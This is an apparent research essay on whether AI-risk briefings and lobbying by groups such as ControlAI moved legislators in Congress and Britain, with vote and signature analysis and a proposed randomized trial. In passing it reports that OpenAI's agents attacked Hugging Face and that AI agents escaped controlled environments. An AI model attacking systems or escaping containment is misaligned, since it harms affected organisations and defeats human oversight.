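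These results support bringing constituents to a meeting, but they don't show that explaining AI risk persuades anyone. The emails and surveys told legislators what voters wanted, and legislators could act on that without deciding whether the voters were right. An advantage of this approach is that members whose committees don't handle AI have voters too. A district poll on AI safeguards might interest a member of the Agriculture Committee more than technical evidence would. An advocate who commissions a poll risks finding that the district opposes safeguards, and the New Mexico experiment suggests that members also act on local opposition.

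### Whether AI is still a new issue

Legislators should be easier to influence before they, their party and their donors have settled on a position. The experiments give this idea some support, but none tested it directly. Zelizer's briefings worked in a legislature where no registered lobbyist represented veterans, although powerful interest groups opposed the flawed bill. The northern student aid campaign of 2018 coincided with a lobbying day held by dozens of colleges on the same subject, and it had no measurable effect. But the southern volunteer also failed, on bills that nobody else was lobbying for, so lobbying on a neglected issue does not always work.

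In their email trial on AI policy with state legislators, Schiff and Schiff found more clicks and webinar registrations in states with less experience in the area. Engagement was also higher in more professional legislatures, which is mildly encouraging for efforts to brief Congress. However, both findings compare states that differ in many other ways, and clicks are the weakest of the outcomes listed.

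That trial took place in late 2021, when AI was a newer issue. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2025), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, observe that early American policymaking on AI appeared bipartisan. By 2026, offices had heard from several AI companies and many advocates, and 107 House Democrats had signed a letter demanding a vote on safeguards. An off-committee member may still know little about loss of control, but she probably has some idea of where her party stands on regulating AI. That makes her less open-minded than the legislators in 2021, although recent incidents may have made her more interested.

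### Lobbying and which bills advance

The experiments mostly test whether information persuades individual legislators, but lobbying may influence which bills a legislature considers more than how its members vote. *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?* (Butler and Miller, 2022) used records from Colorado, Nebraska and Wisconsin that show which organisations supported or opposed each bill. Lobbying did not appear to change the votes of members on the committees that handled the bills. But it strongly predicted which bills reached the agenda, and opposition predicted a bill's outcome better than support did.

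This was not an experiment, so lobbying may not have caused the difference. Organisations might focus their support on bills that already have a good chance of success, or a chair might block a weak bill for the same reasons that groups oppose it. But the finding fits the null results in *The Limits of Lobbying* quite well, since lobbyists could be poor at winning over ordinary members and still be good at influencing whether a chair schedules a bill.

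This strengthens the case for asking committee chairs for meetings first. Advocates may also find it easier to stop a proposal than to pass one. For example, a group opposing a clause that overrides state AI laws may be more likely to succeed than a group seeking a new licensing system, even if their briefings are equally good.

Getting people to discuss an issue also doesn't guarantee that policy will follow. *Looking through a policy window*, a study of the federal AI agenda, found that advocates of AI ethics were remarkably successful at drawing attention to AI's social and ethical effects. They were only partly successful in federal policy, because the government added their concerns to an existing strategy focused on economic growth and international competition. Similarly, members of Congress might start mentioning the danger of losing control of AI in speeches but vote as they did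 before.

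## What followed the AI briefings of 2023 to 2026

Between 2023 and the end of 2026, senators held nine closed forums on AI, advocacy groups briefed staff in scores of congressional offices, and Bernie Sanders invited his colleagues to hear three researchers describe the danger. In the same period, members introduced several bills on advanced AI risk. The advocacy groups report how many meetings they held but say much less about what the people they met did next. Members also had plenty of other reasons to worry about AI in 2026.

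### The Senate's AI Insight Forums

The largest briefing effort came from inside the Senate. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, ran it with fellow Democrat Martin Heinrich and Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. The four called themselves the Senate AI Working Group. In their 2024 roadmap, they explained that they had tried to inform the whole chamber because AI did not fit neatly within any single committee's jurisdiction. They began with three educational briefings in the summer of 2023, which led up to the first classified briefing on AI for all senators.

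The nine "AI Insight Forums" followed that autumn. According to Raw Story, more than 60 senators came to the first, where they listened to technology executives, consumer advocates and ethicists but could not ask questions. Elizabeth Warren complained that the people of Massachusetts had not sent her there to stay silent. Josh Hawley stayed away, and Fortune (2023) quoted his view that "the whole framework is wrong" because it relied on the advice of monopolists. Schumer replied that senators needed to hear from experts on such a technical subject.

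Attendance fell sharply. Tech Policy Press' *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* lists five senators besides the hosts at the ninth forum, on national security: Bill Cassidy, Maggie Hassan, John Hickenlooper, Amy Klobuchar and Ed Markey. All except Klobuchar then sat on HELP, the labour and education committee, but Hickenlooper, Klobuchar and Markey sat on Commerce, which handles more AI bills. The forum was therefore a limited success in briefing members outside the AI committees. It was also mostly about buying and using military AI and competing with China. The eighth forum, for which Malo Bourgon of MIRI wrote his warning about extinction, was much closer to advanced AI risk.

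The organisers hoped to pass bipartisan legislation within a year, according to AP's *Tech titans have 'a very civilized discussion' with senators on artificial intelligence*. Instead they produced the roadmap, which recommended at least $32 billion a year for non-military AI research and left most of the rules to the committees. Fortune (2023) reported in December that Young had been "frankly a little surprised" by how little senators disagreed. Senators can agree more easily before anyone has written a bill, and the Senate passed no general AI safety law over the next three years.

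Later behaviour does not closely match attendance either. By September 2026 Klobuchar was drafting a bill on catastrophic AI risk with Commerce chair Ted Cruz and the new majority leader, John Thune, according to *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026). But Hawley, who had refused to attend the first forum, joined Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, in introducing the AI Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill would make the Department of Energy run a testing programme for advanced AI systems. Violations would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*.

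Hawley and Blumenthal had written one of the strictest AI proposals in Congress, but neither sat on Commerce, the committee that received their bill. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, a Commerce member, became a cosponsor in March 2026. Her position as a subcommittee chair might be enough to get the bill considered, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026), though industry opposition could still stop it. The two senators could not advance the bill, and by June Blackburn was still the only one of the committee's 28 members to have cosponsored it.

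### The Center for AI Policy and ControlAI in Washington

The Center for AI Policy was among the first groups to brief Congress mainly about catastrophic AI risk. Two of its employees met more than 50 congressional staffers. In April 2024 it published a model bill that would have required developers to get a licence for the most capable AI systems, but no member of Congress introduced the bill. In May 2025 the group's director, Jason Green-Lowe, asked the public for donations because it was running out of money, and it wound down soon afterwards.

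The group's closure is better evidence about its donors than about its briefings. Closing may still have wasted much of the work, because it happened about a year before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. If briefings work mainly by giving offices somebody to call after an incident, as Kingdon's account of policy windows suggests, a group that closes before the incident gets little from them.

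ControlAI has become the most visible successor. By early May 2026, its staff had met 18 members of Congress and staff at more than 90 offices. ControlAI's page on its American work gives the number of briefings and constituent messages, but not how many members signed, said or cosponsored anything afterwards. Andrea (2026), writing for ControlAI that March, gave a conversion rate for Britain but only a count of offices for the United States. So there is no published conversion rate for Congress, the legislature that matters most for AI companies based in America. ControlAI also does not say how many of the 90 offices belonged to members outside the AI committees.

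No American rate is available, and the British rate would be a poor guide to it because most of the American meetings were with staff, who cannot sign on a member's behalf.

### Sanders's briefing in September 2026

On 16 September 2026 Sanders held a private, bipartisan briefing for senators on Capitol Hill, scheduled to last an hour. *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm* (Curi, 2026) named three speakers: Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and Ajeya Cotra, who had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. In his invitation, Sanders pointed to a post by Jacob Coxon, who had just quit Anthropic because he thought neither it nor OpenAI, his previous employer, took the dangers seriously.

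The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* contrasted the three speakers with the executives at the 2023 forums and described the speakers as having no direct stake in how Congress writes the rules. That description is fair if it refers to money, but Tegmark's institute campaigns for AI regulation. The article also assumed that cameras had shaped the earlier forums, but Warren had complained that Schumer kept the press out.

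Curi did not name the senators who planned to come, and a private briefing leaves no official attendance list. Outsiders cannot check which committees the guests sat on or compare their later actions with those of absent senators. Cirrone (2026), in *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*, reported three days later that Tegmark thought concern about AI was finally breaking through in Washington. Tegmark had spoken at the briefing, and his institute had hosted a large conference the day before it, so he was well placed to notice a change but was not a neutral judge of it.

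Sanders is the only senator whose actions anyone can follow, and he had made up his mind months earlier. On 29 April he hosted a public panel in the Capitol with Tegmark, David Krueger and two Chinese researchers, where he complained that the Senate had held "no serious discussion" of the threat (Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026)). By August he was asking AI companies to stop building more powerful systems.

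### When Sanders introduced his bill

Sanders had not yet introduced his bill to ban superintelligence when the senators met, though reports conflict on this. On 3 September, his Senate office released a statement saying "I am introducing legislation". Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported only that he had announced the bill, but the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) treated it as introduced, as did Common Dreams a week later. On 15 September, Sanders told an audience in Washington that he would introduce the bill the following week, according to KPCW's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026).

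He did so on 23 September, and the Senate bill, S. 5493, went to the Commerce Committee. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, on 24 September, and it went to the Oversight and Government Reform Committee. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* gives these numbers and dates and reports that neither bill had become law by early November.

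The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would forbid building AI that exceeds human abilities in most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity. It would also pause work on systems trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison. The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*, from Sanders's Senate office, compares this to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

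Sanders announced the bill 13 days before the briefing, so the briefing cannot have caused it. He may have hoped the briefing would recruit cosponsors. Judging whether it did would require knowing which senators attended, then comparing how many of them had joined the bill by December with how many of those who stayed away had.

On 2 December Sanders called AI a "national emergency" on the Senate floor and again demanded a pause and a ban (Phillips, 2026, in *Call Me A Radical*). Sanders, an independent, leads the minority on HELP but does not sit on Commerce, the committee that has his bill, S. 5493. Without a seat there, he could convene experts, write the bill and speak on the floor, but he could not schedule a hearing on it. If Congress takes no further action on his and Casar's bills before it ends in January, they will have to reintroduce them.

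Yassamin Ansari, the Arizona Democrat who spoke at the Oversight roundtable in April, was one of the House bill's original sponsors. After the midterm elections, she asked Democrats to put a pause and a ban at the top of the agenda on the first day of the new Congress. Her actions don't show that the informal roundtable turned her from an interested member into a committed one, because she was already worried about AI when she arrived, and other events in the following five months could have increased her concern.

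### Whether ControlAI influenced the bill

The Sanders–Casar bill resembles ControlAI's Direct Institutional Plan. Both would ban superintelligence and the capabilities likely to lead to it, including automated AI research, and would require developers to get permission for advanced systems. According to TRT Haber's Turkish report *ABD'de süper yapay zekaya 20 yıl hapis önerisi*, ControlAI's leaders praised the bill, especially for defining superintelligence partly by whether a system could overpower the federal government. An adviser who helped draft the bill said its aim was to prevent AI systems from improving themselves without human control.

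This is the best public sign that ControlAI's ideas have reached American legislation, but it is fairly weak. ControlAI would have praised such a bill whoever had suggested it. The Future of Life Institute had been gathering signatures for a ban on superintelligence since October 2025, and its co-founder appeared at Sanders's events in both April and September. A note in a drafter's files showing where the list of banned capabilities came from would be stronger evidence than any resemblance between the bill and ControlAI's ideas.

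The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress that had not agreed on much milder rules. Caleb Max, who leads an association that lobbies for business-friendly AI laws, told reporters that some executives might say they had already passed the bill's threshold, which would make the bill a ban on AI in practice.

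### How 160 meetings produced 125 signatures in Britain

The British campaign has published much better figures. By 5 May 2026, 125 legislators had signed ControlAI's statement. Of those, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. lgonza reports more than 160 meetings and a conversion rate of about 48.5 percent.

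These numbers do not seem to fit together. If 48.5 percent of 160 meetings led to a signature, the total would be about 78, not 125. ControlAI would have needed nearly 260 meetings to get 125 signatures at that rate.

The rate covers only politicians who were not already supporters when the meeting began. It leaves out anyone who signed by email without a meeting, or in person before the briefing started. Constituents sent more than 10,000 emails, which produced an estimated 5 to 10 of the signatures left out. The remaining signers, roughly 37 to 42 people, probably signed because ControlAI's staff wrote to them or because they had heard about the campaign elsewhere.

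The estimate of 78 could be too high or too low. "More than 160" meetings may mean 165 or 180. Some meetings could not have produced a new signature, because the politician already supported the campaign or because the meeting was with officials, such as one at the Prime Minister's office. If there were 20 such meetings, the estimate would fall to about 68.

If some 40 politicians signed without a briefing, then some of the 78 who had one would probably have signed without it too. The 48.5 percent conversion rate therefore probably overstates the effect of a briefing. The effect is the difference between that rate and the share of the same people who would have signed after a good email, which ControlAI has not measured.

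The rate also seems to have risen. García Martínez reported that about one in three of the first 70 or so parliamentarians supported the campaign. If that was 23 people, about 55 supporters came from the next 90 meetings, or 61 percent. ControlAI may have become better at briefing, or later parliamentarians may have found it easier to sign once many colleagues had. But some of the first 70 may have signed later, which would make the improvement look larger than it was.

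The statement people signed says that experts and company chief executives have called extinction risk a global priority, that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security", and that Britain should introduce the binding regulation it promised for the most powerful systems. It does not ask for a ban. A Labour politician who signs it is partly asking the Labour government to keep its word. A member of Congress who signed something similar would be taking a much smaller step than one who cosponsored Sanders's bill.

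### The comparison with other British campaigns

lgonza compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns to judge whether 125 signatures is a lot, and concluded that ControlAI was the fastest or close to it and had fewer resources than any comparable campaign. The writers belong to Torchbearer Community, which some of ControlAI's staff founded, and ControlAI commented on a draft. The writers disclosed these ties and published their figures, so readers can check the conclusion.

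Two of the eight are not very informative, because Greenpeace's Climate Vote collected pledges from voters and the Palestine Solidarity Campaign's pledge was for local councillors. Two others, the Conservative Environment Network and Results UK, built up looser memberships over 15 and 40 years. The remaining four asked members of Parliament to put their names to something specific. The monthly rates below are calculated from lgonza's figures.

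| Campaign | Signatures | Period | Signatures per month | Who signed, and what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask | 412 | 3.5 years | 9.8 | MPs, a parliamentary motion for a climate law |
| ControlAI | 125 | 16 months | 7.8 | MPs, peers and devolved legislators, a statement |
| People's Pledge | 87 | 12 months | 7.3 | MPs, support for a referendum on EU membership |
| Zero Hour | 246 | 5.5 years | 3.7 | MPs and peers, support for a climate bill |
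| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | About 50 | 3 years | 1.4 | Conservative MPs, open letters |

ControlAI comes second, and ranks lower counting only MPs. It had signed up roughly 46 MPs after 16 months, or about three a month, compared with more than seven a month for the People's Pledge. It does better per employee. Its three or so parliamentary staff each brought in about 2.6 signatures a month, while the Big Ask had 10 to 20 people on parliamentary work who each brought in less than one. Zero Hour had only one or two people, who each brought in between 1.9 and 3.7. That rate is hard to distinguish from ControlAI's, and Zero Hour sustained it for more than five years, by which time it must have already signed up the supporters who were easiest to persuade.

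According to lgonza, ControlAI reached 8.9 percent of all parliamentarians, slightly more than the 6.8 percent of councillors who signed the Palestine pledge. The 8.9 percent figure appears to be wrong. It seems to come from dividing all 125 signatories, including 32 from devolved legislatures, by Westminster's membership of about 1,400. The 93 Westminster signatories make up about 6.6 percent of that membership.

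The comparison is also unfair to ControlAI in other ways. Thom Yorke, the musician, was at the Big Ask's launch, and about 200,000 people wrote letters for the campaign. The People's Pledge campaigned for something 61 percent of the public already wanted. ControlAI started with no contacts in Parliament, and few politicians had heard of its subject. Its results are good evidence that a small group can get legislators to sign a statement about an unfamiliar danger. But the Big Ask's climate bill was in the government's legislative programme 18 months after the campaign began, and ControlAI had nothing comparable after 16 months.

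A signature also loses its value when the member who signed leaves office. The Conservative Environment Network once had more than 130 MPs, but only 49 after the 2024 UK election. A much smaller share of Congress will leave in January 2027, but their support will go with them.

### Debates, an amendment and hearings abroad

Besides signing, ControlAI's supporters in Britain pursued debates and legislation. The House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence and extinction risk, and a Commons committee approved time for another. In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports the campaign, drafted an amendment to a government cybersecurity bill with ControlAI's help. Eleven MPs from three parties backed it.

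The amendment, known as NC12, would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency that threatened large-scale harm to life, critical infrastructure or national security. The minister would also have to report on possible causes of such emergencies, including the development of superintelligence. The House had not yet debated the amendment in early May, and backbenchers table many amendments that never become law. lgonza therefore slightly overstates the case in calling its tabling the first time Parliament had considered binding powers framed around catastrophic AI risk.

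NC12 is still the clearest case of a briefing campaign affecting the text of a proposed law. ControlAI helped write it, and Sobel, a ControlAI supporter, tabled it on 18 March, before Mythos Preview or the Hugging Face attack could have given him the idea. At this stage the case fits the subsidy theory better than the persuasion theory, since ControlAI was helping a convinced legislator do what he wanted. But Sobel had to be convinced first, and ControlAI had searched through hundreds of parliamentarians to find someone like him.

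The Canadian results look stronger than the British debates because they involved formal hearings. Andrea says that ControlAI's work led to a series of hearings in Parliament on AI risk and superintelligence. One employee had met 100 Canadian lawmakers in about nine months. The witnesses included three people from ControlAI, as well as Bourgon, Krueger, and Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute. Since three witnesses came from one small campaign group, the committee evidently knew of it. But Andrea does not say who proposed the hearings or whether that person had already met ControlAI, so it is unclear whether the committee would have studied the subject anyway.

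In the United States, hearings depend mostly on committee chairs, so a hundred meetings with other members might produce supportive statements but no hearing.

### What else could explain Congress's interest

Congress's interest in advanced AI grew during a year of alarming news. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and in September several employees issued public warnings as they left AI companies. Comparing dates can rule out some of these events as the cause of a bill, since an event cannot have caused a bill that already existed.

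| Step | Date | After Mythos Preview? | After the Hugging Face attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | September 2025 | No | No |
| NC12 in Britain | March 2026 | No | No |
| Draft Great American AI Act | June 2026 | Yes | No |
| Secure AI Development Act | 21 July 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act | Late July 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| Sanders announces his ban | 3 September 2026 | Yes | Yes |

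The July bills probably did not originate as a response to the attack. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a June draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), which already covered frontier AI in its first title. The *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) dates from 21 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company worked out only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Senate offices rarely write a bill overnight, so the attack may have affected when the sponsors introduced the Senate bill or how they described it, but probably not whether they wrote it.

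The attack is a more likely cause of what members did later. In September, ten House members from both parties urged their leaders to speed up AI oversight bills and cited AI agents that had escaped controlled environments (ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). Hawley's questions to OpenAI were about the attack. In the release issued with their bill, Sanders and Casar also listed hacking by AI models among the things people had learned in recent months (republished in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*).

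The reasons members give in public are imperfect evidence of what moved them. A representative whom an advocate convinced in March would still mention the Hugging Face attack in a September letter, because a recent attack persuades colleagues better than a private conversation does. The briefing might also have made the attack matter more to her, in which case both contributed to the letter.

**Company insiders.** Sanders named Coxon's resignation as a reason for the September briefing, but he had announced his bill before Coxon quit. Warnings from AI companies' leaders probably mattered more. During the week of Sanders's December speech, Anthropic's chief executive delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, and OpenAI's leaders called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Advocates had been quoting such people to legislators since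 2023, but they cannot take credit for what those people said in 2026.

**Public opinion.** Sanders told the Senate that voters had rewarded candidates who opposed AI's advance "in every part of this country". Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that about 45 measures on data centres appeared on ballots in November and some 33 restrictive ones passed, mostly over often local concerns such as electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. In September the House had planned a vote on the Ratepayer Protection Act, which covers the cost of powering data centres. Voters could see this part of AI policy on their bills, and it reached the floor schedule before anything on loss of control, although ControlAI had not asked for it. This suggests that public opinion influenced the legislative agenda more than briefings did, at least in the House.

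Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reported that the bill's sponsors wanted it to be a top priority if Democrats won Congress, and Democrats did win. Possible 2028 presidential candidates were also publishing AI plans that month. A Democrat who takes up advanced AI in 2027 may therefore be following her party's voters and likely nominees, whether or not an advocate briefed her office.

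**Industry lobbying and campaign spending.** Most of the causes above would make briefings look more effective than they were, but industry opposition could make them look less effective. OpenAI asked Congress in September for mandatory national safety rules, based on requirements it said it already met, while a political fund financed by its president spent money opposing state regulation. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that companies should police safety and that rushing to regulate would mean losing to China. A briefing could have convinced a Republican member who then did nothing because her party's leader opposed regulation or because she feared a well-funded opponent. In Britain, ministers held at least 530 meetings on AI with the industry and its supporters between late 2024 and the end of 2025, compared with about one with ControlAI. ControlAI was concentrating on backbenchers, but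 ministers decide which bills the government supports.

The record makes it unlikely that briefings were the main cause of what Congress did in 2026, though a smaller effect is plausible. The members who acted first, such as Hawley and Sanders, had become interested in other ways. Nobody has published enough about the 90 offices ControlAI visited to show whether they behaved differently from the other 445 or so.

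### Comparing briefed and unbriefed offices

A researcher could look for that smaller effect in the briefings already held. ControlAI would share, in confidence, which offices it briefed and when. The researcher would match each briefed office with an unbriefed one of the same party and chamber, with similar committee seats and a similar earlier record on AI. She would then count both groups' public steps on advanced AI risk, such as cosponsorships, letters and floor speeches that mention loss of control.

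Events like the Hugging Face attack affected both groups, so she could subtract the change in the unbriefed offices from the change in the briefed ones. In an invented example, the share of briefed offices that had taken such a step rose from 4 percent before July to 20 percent by December, while the share of unbriefed offices rose from 2 to 14 percent. Subtracting the 12-point rise in the unbriefed offices from the 16-point rise in the briefed ones leaves 4 points that could be attributed to the briefings.

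Even those 4 points might be due to something else, because offices that accept a meeting about superintelligence are probably more curious about it than offices that don't. The researcher could check by counting the steps offices took on AI subjects that the briefings did not cover, such as data centres' electricity costs or AI lessons in schools. If the briefed offices had also taken more steps than the others on those subjects, general interest in AI would be the likely reason, but if they had done more only on loss of control, the briefings would be a much better explanation.

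Random selection would properly control for curiosity, and January 2027 is a good time to start because a new Congress begins then, when all bills must be reintroduced and none has cosponsors yet. A group could choose 200 offices it has never contacted, half of them from outside the AI committees, and arrange them in similar pairs. A coin toss would decide which office in each pair is invited to a briefing in February and which waits until September. In August, the researcher would compare all the offices invited in February with all those still waiting. She would have to keep offices that declined in the invited group, because leaving them out would tilt that group toward curious offices again.

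If another serious incident happened that spring, it would affect both groups and make the trial more useful. A gap between the groups soon after the February meetings would suggest that briefings persuade people directly, while a gap that appeared only after the incident would suggest that they prepare an office to act when something goes wrong. The second result would be a strong argument for briefing members with no current role in AI policy, because it would be hard to get an appointment with them by the time they needed the information.

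A trial of 200 offices could still detect only a large effect, and the effect would have to be even larger if briefed members talked to members on the waiting list. The advocates would also have to leave 100 offices alone for seven months, which is a lot to ask of people who think time is short. But a group the size of ControlAI's American team could not have reached most of those offices in that time anyway.
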